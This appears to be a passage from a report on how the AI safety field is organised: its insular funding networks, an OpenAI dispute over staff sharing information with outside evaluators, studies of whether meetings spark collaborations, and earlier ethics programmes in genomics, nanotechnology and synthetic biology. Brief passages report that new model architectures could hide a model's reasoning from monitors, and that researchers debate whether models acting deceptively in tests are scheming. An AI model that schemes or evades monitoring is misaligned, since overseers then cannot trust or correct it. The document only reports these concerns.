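The researchers who worry most about extreme risks have also built their own institutions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these both recruit people and produce ideas. A student might join a campus reading group, get career advice from the same circle, go to work for an AI company and read safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings.

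AI safety funding has come from a few donors. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants across this community, then folded later that year when his exchange went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that another foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The programmes that train new safety researchers rely on largely the same donors. Many of the people involved live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

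A newcomer can therefore train, find funding, publish and get hired without dealing with a law school or an outside reviewer. People inside the community have practical reasons for working this way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone familiar was "just so much easier" than checking out a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy.

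Urgency also plays a part, because a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years sees little point in waiting for a journal. The community did not choose all of this separation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed its concerns as "very fringe", and American federal agencies have had little interest in funding alignment work. People who could not get university jobs or public grants for this research created other places to do it.

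Ahmed and colleagues describe practices and do not count people, so their paper does not show how much of the field belongs to this community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the community's culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. For research, that is now doubtful, since most safety papers at the big machine learning conferences come from outside the known safety organisations and their funders. The community's influence on policy and careers could still be much larger than its share of papers.

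### What company staff may tell outsiders

AI companies attract safety researchers with money and access to models. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Many researchers also believe serious work on the newest models is possible only inside a company, though some employees say they get little more access than academics do.

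Researchers inside AI companies may not be free to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look. Researchers began to avoid projects they didn't expect to get approved, so outsiders never learn that a question was open. This is one anonymous account, but companies have obvious reasons to hold back results that would alarm the public or help a competitor.

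A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 was about how freely staff may talk to outside safety experts. After the Hugging Face incident, the company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, published by Scripps News.

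The three researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the lesson for remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

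OpenAI rejected this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach that went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They also said that they had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that many of the company's researchers worked productively with outside safety groups.

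According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company believed that the three had told an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs, or architectures. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set messages to that person to disappear. The three had been warning colleagues that new architectures could make AI systems harder to monitor. Current models write out much of their reasoning in readable words, and a different design might not.

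Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. Under either account, an independent expert would need to know about a model's architecture to judge whether monitoring will keep working, but architectures are among a company's most valuable secrets. Even when Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it told its people to share information with them except in categories such as model architectures.

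On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

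Such contracts give access to a few chosen specialists. A law professor or a welfare charity would still have to rely on whatever those specialists can publish.

### When separation helps

Scatter has costs, but some of it may be useful. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who each choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old treatment works but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and they start with different hunches. In each round, everyone uses the treatment they currently think is better, shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

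Anyone who gives up on the new treatment stops producing evidence about it. If everyone gives up, the group never finds out that it was wrong.

Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one works 50.1% of the time, but researchers know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. About 46% of trials with 1,000 patients will point the wrong way. Someone who is 52% confident that the new treatment is better and then sees only 485 successes drops to 49% and goes back to the old one. If all the researchers see every result, one misleading trial can make everyone who was unsure give up on the new treatment at once. In a ring, where each person hears from only two neighbours, a misleading result spreads more slowly, and someone on the far side may keep testing long enough to correct it. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often than a fully connected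 group, but took longer.

Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was correct, but researchers took about three decades to return to it. If fewer of them had known about the study, a few might have kept working on the theory.

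Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with other numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Sparse connections helped only when the question was very hard, with a small group, few trials per round and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise, connected groups were just as reliable, and faster. In the ulcer-style example, if the new treatment worked either 55% or 45% of the time, fewer than one in a thousand trials of 1,000 patients each would mislead, so separating researchers would not make them more reliable.

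Some questions in AI safety may fall in that narrow range. Researchers disagree about whether models that behave deceptively in tests are scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own aims, and the evidence is easy to read either way. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), quoted in Transformer, compared this work to the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which enthusiasts over-interpreted their animals' behavior. They also worried that a small set of overlapping authors from one close community had written most of the papers on scheming. In Zollman's terms, these authors may be too well connected to one another.

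The model's result is no reason to separate the lawyer from the engineer, because everyone in the model tests the same two options and could have collected anyone else's data. The lawyer cannot run the engineer's tests, and the engineer does not know what the statute requires, so each needs the other's help. Separation can be wasteful even among people who do the same kind of work. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, who seldom take part in that field's conferences, keep rediscovering methods it already had.

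## What a meeting changes

The lawyer in the welfare case needs to find an engineer. A university website gives her names and publications, but it doesn't show which engineers have a free month in the spring, which have access to the right models, or which would be difficult to write a paper with. Economists use the term "search costs" for the time and effort of finding a suitable collaborator and judging whether to work together. These come before the project's coordination costs, and if they are too high, she will settle for someone in the law school.

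The difficulty of finding collaborators may also help explain homophily in co-authorship networks, where researchers tend to work with people like themselves. They may prefer such colleagues, or they may only know more about them. If not knowing about other researchers is a large part of the reason, a well-run meeting should change who works with whom.

It is hard to test whether meeting leads people to collaborate. People who go to conferences are probably already keener to collaborate, and two people who write a paper after a conference may have planned it beforehand. The best studies therefore rely on chance to decide who meets.

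### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues built an experiment into a real grant competition. Harvard offered $800,000, mostly as fifteen grants of $50,000, for new medical uses of imaging technology. This work needs imagers, who know the scanners, and clinicians, who know the diseases, and few people are both. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012.

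The 402 participants were researchers from Harvard and its hospitals. Each evening, the organisers split them at random among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. Every participant had a poster that explained a research idea and what it needed to succeed. Half the people in each room stood beside their posters for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants from all three nights. Two people from different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as two people from the same room, but they had missed the 90 minutes in which they could have talked. So the experiment measures what conversation adds to the information in the booklet.

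Nineteen of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room later applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report these rates as 0.28% and 0.16%, a 75% increase. At the lower rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room accounts for about eight of the 19 joint applications.

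Eight is a small number to base an estimate on. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 4% to 112%. Even that range may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the main regression is significant only at the 10% level, and an interval calculated from it would just include zero. The sessions probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

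Sharing a room had about a third of the effect of working at the same hospital, and about a hundredth of the effect of having already written a paper together. Two-thirds of all applications included only one person from the events, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere.

The sessions took about 600 hours of researchers' time, or 75 hours for each extra joint application. Whether that time was well spent depends on what the applications led to. Early analysis of the reviewers' scores showed no difference between applications from same-room pairs and the rest. Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events are worth the time.

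### A hundred people

The Harvard rates give a first guess at what a national forum might produce. A group of 100 people contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. About 8 of those pairs would apply for a grant together without the sessions (0.16%), and about 14 would with them (0.28%). The sessions would therefore add about six joint applications, though the confidence interval ranges from almost none to nine.

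This finding may not apply to AI safety forums. The Harvard researchers had a grant to apply for and a deadline four weeks away. They worked in one university system, within a few miles of each other, and could already look one another up in a shared database. A forum that brings together officials and company staff from several cities to discuss AI safety, with no money attached, has none of these advantages.

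The calculation also assumes that all 100 people meet in one room, but nobody could talk to 99 others in 90 minutes. If the organisers split them into three rooms, as the Harvard design would require, only 1,617 pairs would share a room and the gain would drop from six joint applications to two. The real event also produced about two extra applications per 100 people (eight among 402).

### The conference that never happened

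The second natural experiment came from a hurricane. The American Political Science Association was due to open its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August, but cancelled it less than 48 hours beforehand because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. When Campos, Leon and McQuillin studied the cancellation in *Lost in the Storm*, they knew who would have been there because the programme was already public.

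Campos and colleagues compared the people on that programme with participants in the association's meetings of 2009 to 2011. Something else might have changed in political science in 2012, so they also tracked a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which went ahead every year. If collaboration fell only among the 2012 participants of the cancelled meeting, the cancellation was the likely cause. The data cover 17,467 academics and 86 million possible pairs. They excluded pairs who were already presenting a paper together, and looked for new joint papers one to four years later.

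The cancellation cut a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Using their simplest calculation, Campos and colleagues estimate that 76 partnerships were lost. Departments also interview job candidates at the association's meeting, so the cancellation might have reduced collaboration by disrupting hiring, but they looked for signs of that and found none.

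The 76 partnerships among the 4,203 people on the programme come to 1.8 per hundred people, close to the Harvard figure. The match is partly luck, because one study counts grant applications within weeks and the other counts papers that took years. But the events were very different, and both figures suggest that a meeting of a few hundred people produces a handful of new partnerships. Far more people meet than form partnerships, so organisers who count new connections, as those of Australia's AI safety forum do, could record thousands where a study like these would find five or six joint projects.

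The political scientists did not write noticeably fewer papers without their conference. They seem to have found other co-authors, though the figures are too noisy to be sure. Their choice of co-authors did change. Campos and colleagues measured clustering, the tendency of a person's co-authors to have also written with one another. Clustering fell over time for the participants of every meeting, as people added co-authors from outside their circle, but among the association's meetings it fell least for the cancelled one. Conferences therefore seem to make groups of co-authors less closed, although the result is statistically significant only after excluding people who were on both conferences' programmes that year.

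The partnerships that did form after the cancelled meeting also published in weaker journals, on average five places lower in a ranking of about 150. The loss was clearest for people who had not written together before and for people at different institutions, though a direct test could not confirm that these groups lost more than others. A conference might improve papers by letting co-authors sit down together or by helping people find better co-authors. Campos and colleagues favour the second explanation. If sitting down together were the reason, the cancellation should have hurt papers more when both co-authors were due to attend than when only one was, and they found no such difference.

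### What happens to work already begun

A meeting can also affect the research that participants bring to it. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used the same cancellation to study 29,142 conference papers. Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited. The estimates imply that holding the meeting would have raised this share by five or six percentage points, a gain of about 40%.

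De Leon and McQuillin considered two explanations. One is advertising, where people hear a talk and later cite the paper. The other is maturation, where preparing the talk and getting comments improves the paper or keeps its author from abandoning it. Papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to exist anywhere online two years later, which suggests maturation. The gain was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience, and for them it seemed to come through maturation. Established authors' papers showed hints of advertising, with extra citations from people in the same conference session.

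After cancelling the meeting, the association had posted printed programmes to everyone, so participants could still find out about each other's papers. Like the Harvard booklet, the programme did not fully replace the meeting. Half an hour of hard questions about a draft might help a young researcher at a national forum more than making many new contacts.

### Choosing who sits together

Some of the best evidence on whether organisers can do better than assigning people to rooms at random comes from Scialog, a series of three-day meetings on subjects such as energy storage and the chemistry of cells. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit American funder, runs the series. About 50 early-career scientists attend each meeting. The organisers assign them to discussion groups of about ten and to small groups of three or four, and at the end the participants form teams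 and compete for grants.

A computer program scores possible meeting timetables for how well they mix disciplines, methods and people who don't know each other. Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, noticed that many timetables scored about equally well, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary. For one meeting, they reconstructed 2,500 timetables that the organisers could have used. If sitting together made no difference, the pairs who later teamed up would have spent about as much time together under the alternatives as they did at the meeting. They would have spent less time together under more than 99% of the alternatives. The only exceptions kept the real small groups and changed the larger ones.

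Most of the effect came from the small groups. Among pairs who had not known each other, 15% of those who shared a small-group session of about half an hour went on to write a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those who did not share one but could have under another timetable. The first rate is 8.7 times the second.

The format of the Scialog meetings helps explain the difference from Harvard's 0.28%. Participants had three days, about 50 possible partners and a grant competition that began before they went home. Nearly everyone was going to join some team, so the seating may have determined which teams formed without increasing their number. Scialog has no comparison meeting to test this. Time spent together had no significant effect on whether a team won its grant. Three of the six researchers on the study worked for the funder that runs the meetings, though the test against alternative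 timetables would be hard to bias in the funder's favour.

*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) examines teams of three at the same meetings. The welfare case might need such a team, with a social scientist to estimate how many claimants appeal. Only 52 of about 114,000 possible trios formed a team. Half an hour with all three people in one group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team, compared with 2.4 times higher odds for the same amount of contact between only two of them.

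In Zajdela and Landry's model, three people who never met have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of forming a team. Half an hour together makes that 22 times more likely, but the chance is still only about 1 in 900. They say their results are not causal evidence, since they did not compare the real timetable with alternatives. If the pattern holds, though, an organiser who wants an engineer, a lawyer and a social scientist to work together would do better to seat all three at one table than to introduce them in pairs.

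### Does meeting join unlike people?

The studies disagree about whether meetings connect people from different fields, and that question matters more for AI safety than the size of the average effect. A forum that only helped engineers find other engineers would leave the expertise as scattered as before.

The Harvard results are the most discouraging at first sight because, as far as their small numbers can show, only people who already worked on the same kind of illness benefited from sharing a room. Boudreau and colleagues report that for pairs in the same clinical area, such as two people studying cancer, sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35% to 0.94%. Their counts imply an even sharper contrast. Of the roughly 820 same-room pairs who shared a clinical area, 11 applied together, a rate of 1.3%. Only 8 other same-room pairs did so. Among pairs from different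 clinical areas, the rate was about 0.14% whether or not they had shared a room.

Pairs with one imager and one clinician gained about as much from sharing a room as other pairs did. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on nine joint applications, but it suggests that people with different skills can benefit from meeting, perhaps most when they care about the same problem. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that common ground may make it easier to turn a conversation into a project, and that doctors trained in one clinical area find it hard to move to another.

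The hurricane study is usually read in a similar way. Cancelling the conference, which had 52 main themes, halved people's chance of writing with someone new from their own theme but barely affected partnerships across themes. However, that result covers everyone named on the programme, including co-authors who may never have planned to travel. When Campos and colleagues kept only the people certain to attend, the loss within themes shrank, was no longer significant, and was smaller than the loss across themes. The finding that holds up best is that the cancellation reduced partnerships between universities, with no clear effect on those within one.

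Scialog deliberately mixed disciplines in its groups, and strangers in them teamed up readily. That is more encouraging, but all of these scientists had accepted an invitation to discuss a shared topic, and Zajdela and colleagues did not report whether pairs from distant disciplines gained as much as pairs from close ones.

The results are easier to reconcile if differences in workplace and skill are separated from differences in interest. Meetings seem able to connect people who work in different places and have different skills, provided they are interested in the same problem, but have not yet been shown to create that shared interest. For the welfare case, this favours one session on automated benefit decisions, open to every profession, over separate sessions on law and machine learning. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments brought lawyers and engineers together.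 Two cancer researchers with different equipment have far more in common than a lawyer and an engineer do, including an idea of what counts as evidence.

### How long the effect lasts

People may forget a good conversation within a month. Zajdela and colleagues modelled the chance that two people team up as rising while they talk and decaying when they stop. In the simplest version, the chance always returns to its starting level. A version with a threshold fitted the Scialog data better than that one and six other candidates. In it, the effect of a brief chat fades, but a pair who talk for long enough settle at a permanently higher chance of working together. A few long conversations would therefore do more to encourage collaboration than many short ones. However, the data stop at the end of a three-day meeting, so they can't show whether the increase lasts beyond it.

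The longest follow-up, from Harvard, is *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020), which tracked six years of publications by 15,817 pairs of people from the 2012 events. Electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom, so the researchers could distinguish people who had a conversation from those who had only been nearby.

Pairs who talked and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together than comparable pairs who had not. Pairs from the same field wrote 0.98 fewer. These figures can hardly be averages over everyone who met, since any two Harvard medical faculty have a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year. They are safer to read as showing the direction of the effect than as forecasts of its size. People with moderately similar interests also picked up about twice as many of each other's research topics, while those with very similar or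 very different interests picked up few.

Meeting even seems to have made some colleagues less likely to cite each other. Same-field pairs who had talked cited each other about three to seven times less than pairs from more distant fields who had not, which Lane and colleagues interpret as rivalry. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that people in the same clinical area were the ones who applied for grants together. The two studies may measure similarity differently, since the later one separates a person's training from their current interests. Another possibility is that similarity helps at first but hurts later, when two specialists are pursuing the same discovery.

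Lane and colleagues found that common knowledge matters more for early collaborations than for later ones. A four-week grant deadline suits people who can start work at once, but a lawyer and an engineer would first need some months to learn what the other means by "error". An organiser who surveys participants a month after a forum will therefore tend to miss the partnerships between disciplines, the ones the forum most needs to produce.

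## Research communities built around genomics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

The experiments on meetings follow people for six years at most and measure outputs, namely grant applications, papers and citations. A government that pays for a forum usually wants an outcome, a change that results from it, such as a safer laboratory or a new law.

Evidence about outcomes comes mostly from history. Since the 1970s, governments and foundations have repeatedly paid lawyers, ethicists and social scientists to work on a new technology alongside its inventors. None of these programmes had a control group, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without them. But some ran for decades, long enough to show where the money went and which rules changed afterwards.

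### Four days at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a laboratory might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments, a conference, and an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research.

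The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* records that the NIH sponsored it and that attendance was by invitation only. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 150 scientists from around the world attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants had to decide whether to lift the pause, and on what conditions. They had little data on the risks, but most agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines.

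The NIH had set up its advisory committee four months earlier, and the committee met in San Francisco as soon as the conference ended. In July 1976, less than a year and a half later, the NIH issued guidelines that sorted experiments by potential danger and matched each kind to a set of precautions, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. For riskier work, the guidelines also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

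Few meetings lead to rules so quickly. It surely helped that a committee was already waiting for the advice and that the NIH could make its guidelines a condition of its grants. But that condition did not bind companies that took no government money.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the NIH's public hearing on its draft guidelines. Some speakers worried about privately funded research, others thought the experiments were spreading before anyone understood the risks, and others wanted the public to have more say. Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, warned that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules and suggested that the NIH also consult civic groups. The NIH published the guidelines largely as the scientific experts had recommended.

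The conference also narrowed the subject. Earlier in the decade, people had argued about whether anyone should ever redesign human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that after Asilomar the American debate turned to the escape of modified microbes, the regulation of laboratories and the freedom of scientists. Biological weapons also got little attention. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* connects this to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had campaigned against such weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the treaty banning them came into force only a month after the conference.

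The meeting's narrow scope probably helped it succeed. In four days, microbiologists could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but they could not have settled what people may do to human heredity, a question that a more varied guest list would have raised. The drawback was that no committee was responsible for the questions they left out.

### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Its planners knew that eugenicists had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation in America and mass murder in Germany. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at the NIH, announced that part of the budget would fund research on the project's effects on society. The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

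Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace the funding of the Human Genome Project's ethics programme. The NIH genome centre first gave the programme 3% of its budget and soon raised this to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, added 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials over the lack of such a fund. By the end of the 1999 financial year the two agencies had spent about $76 million. The Department of Energy later closed its programme, but the NIH still runs one. As genome research has grown, the NIH's annual ethics funding has risen from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021.

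The ELSI programme clearly created a research field. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, and ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. It has funded several centres of excellence since 2004, and in 2020 it spent about $4 million, or 18% of its budget, on training and early careers. Other countries copied the model. For instance, the Dutch government set aside 4% of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001.

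Some genome scientists thought the money for ELSI research should go to science. Some bioethicists feared that scholars funded by the project would not criticise it, or would study only the uses of its results and not the project itself. More recently, critics have complained that ELSI researchers exaggerate speculative harms. Greenbaum (2013), in *Grand challenge*, reports a blunter version of this complaint, that a "large standing army of academic ethicists" who know little about industry will always find battles to fight.

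### Who turns research into policy

At first the programme consisted of grants to academics and a working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine. The group, led by the psychologist Nancy Wexler, set up task forces on insurance and privacy and drafted policy options. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee concluded that the programme mainly supported academic research, and proposed an advisory commission to deal with policy, paid for with some of the grant money.

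The working group broke up four years later. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on genetics and behaviour. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused him of interfering with its budget and its public positions. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from giving opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not an independent commission. Andrews also reported Watson's explanation for setting up the programme: "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." The quotation is weak evidence of his motives, since Watson liked to provoke and Andrews had fallen out with the institute.

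Collins and the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. In December 1996 the reviewers found that the working group's mandate was too broad for one body. They recommended a smaller committee to oversee the grants and a separate advisory committee on genetics and public policy, reporting to the secretary of health. The remaining members of the working group resigned. Later advisers at the genome institute mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

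Dolan and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group whose agenda he could not control, or he may have moved its policy work to bodies better placed to do it. The health department did set up advisory committees on genetics, which lasted until 2011. Both explanations can be true, but grant recipients no longer had a working group to carry their findings to government, and in 2005 the institute's advisers wrote that the law did not allow a grant programme to develop policy recommendations.

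The programme was created to bring in lawyers and economists, but a review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the funded projects. The review suggested that the NIH's standard research grant might be the reason.

### Credit for the 2008 law

Supporters often point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Dolan and colleagues list it among the programme's concrete results, and there is a reasonable case for this. In January 1991 a programme workshop named genetic discrimination by employers and insurers as one of four research priorities. The insurance task force's recommendations went into President Clinton's health care bill, which failed. A 1996 law then stopped insurers from treating a healthy person's genetic test result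 as an existing illness.

This sequence shows that the programme raised the problem early, but not that Congress needed the programme in order to act. Members of Congress had introduced bills against genetic discrimination since the mid-1990s, and by 2008 the working group had been gone for eleven years. Dolan and colleagues are not neutral, since Dolan works at a centre the programme has funded since 2019. They admit that scholars have argued for thirty years about whether ELSI research does or should directly affect policy.

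A Supreme Court case is a better example because the steps are easier to trace. ELSI researchers studied the effects of gene patents, and a government advisory committee on genetics used their findings in a report. That report was part of the evidence when the Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. The committee had put the research into a form the Court could use. Dolan and colleagues think it would be wrong to demand a direct effect on policy from every research programme. They want the funder to make clear who is responsible for translating research into policy, and to train and support academics if it gives them that job.

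### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre. In 2005 the US National Science Foundation created two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first award to Arizona State was $6.2 million, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. Both centres ran until 2016.

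The Arizona centre called its method real-time technology assessment. Its staff mapped who was researching what, tracked how the values of scientists and the public were changing, brought people together to discuss possible futures, and studied whether this work had influenced the scientists. The centre also placed social scientists in laboratories. Changing a technology is easier while researchers are still choosing materials than after firms have built factories. The same reasoning supports involving a lawyer before a welfare department buys an AI agent.

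The most complete study of the centre's effect on its field is *Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019). Youtie and colleagues collected 1,760 publications on the social side of nanotechnology and mapped the 467 authors who had written at least two of them. The centre's senior members made up only 3% of these authors but had an average of 7.3 co-authors each, compared with 2.0 for people outside the centre. They also lay on the shortest paths between other authors about twenty times as often as outsiders did.

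Youtie and colleagues conclude that the centre was the hub of an emerging network. The network was loose, however, with only 40% of authors in connected groups and up to 13 steps between connected authors. After seven years of funding, most researchers in the field were not connected to the hub. An earlier study by other researchers, covering papers from 2003 to 2010, found that people working on nanotechnology's ethical and social issues formed silos around particular topics.

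One of the main citation results is hard to check. Youtie and colleagues report that the centre's papers made up more than 10% of the literature and drew 14% of its citations, almost a third more than their share. That implies a share of about 10.6%, or some 187 papers. But they also count 292 publications associated with the centre. If all 292 were part of that literature, they made up 16.6% of it and drew fewer citations than expected.

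The centre's papers also differed little from other papers in how they mixed disciplines. Their references were slightly more varied (0.69 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they appeared in a slightly narrower range of journals. Youtie and colleagues accept that social scientists may mix disciplines this way even without a centre, and that their study cannot prove the centre caused the network to form. The centre's grant paid for the study, which was part of the centre's own assessment.

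Evidence of change outside the social sciences comes mainly from interviews. Some environmental scientists told the interviewers that, when writing up a study of nanoparticles, they had chosen to name products children were likely to eat because that would matter to the public. One of them was unsure how much credit the centre deserved. Their paper did not cite the centre, so a citation count would have missed this influence. Small changes like this may be the most that such a centre can achieve, and they are nearly impossible to add up.

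### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists use engineering methods to design living cells. In 2006 the National Science Foundation funded a large synthetic biology research centre, led from Berkeley. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow led the centre's Human Practices division, which covered ethics, security and social science.

Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted anthropologists and biologists to define problems together, which would have given the anthropologists a say in what the biologists did and how they did it. They called this collaboration and distinguished it from cooperation, where each discipline does its own task and hands over the result. Rabinow did not want to repeat the genome programme, in which ethicists studied the consequences of work that biologists had already chosen.

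The arrangement failed, and within about five years Rabinow no longer led the division. In a 2012 book, he and Bennett blamed the biologists' indifference and the unequal power between the two sides, since the biologists could ignore the anthropologists without harming their own careers. The engineers reportedly complained that the anthropologists gave them too little practical help, especially on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse.

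These explanations are compatible. The engineers wanted a service and the anthropologists wanted a partnership, and apparently nobody had agreed on which it would be before the grant began. The welfare case could go wrong in the same way if the engineer expected the lawyer to approve a finished system while the lawyer expected to help decide whether the department should use one. Dolan and colleagues report similar obstacles in genomics, where scholars complain of time pressure, differing ideas about knowledge, limited knowledge of each other's fields, and unequal power.

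Control of the money seems to have mattered. Biologists ran the Berkeley centre as a whole, and a geneticist could overrule the genome project's working group. In Arizona the social scientists held the grant themselves. They had no such public break with the scientists, but the scientists were also free to ignore them.

### How young fields grow

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) compares bioethics, environmentalism, the conservative legal movement and other fields. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drew on histories of these fields and chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. His main conclusion was that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

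He studied bioethics most closely. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other early funders spent roughly $10–20 million on the field. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and students learned the subject largely from a textbook by two of the institute's early staff.

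Money alone does not explain this. Muehlhauser relies on the historian Robert Baker, who argues that the American Medical Association had stopped making authoritative statements on ethics at the start of the twentieth century. When heart transplants and research scandals raised hard questions, courts and government commissions needed advice, and the new bioethicists were available to give it. European doctors faced the same technologies, but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. This comparison is the closest these cases come to a test of the counterfactual, although America and Europe differed in many other ways.

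The study also includes fields that grew slowly. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines, courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged the chemists whose help they needed. Supporters of cryonics, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, also antagonized scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue. Muehlhauser thinks these quarrels plausibly stunted both fields. AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who often dismiss each other's concerns, may run a similar risk.

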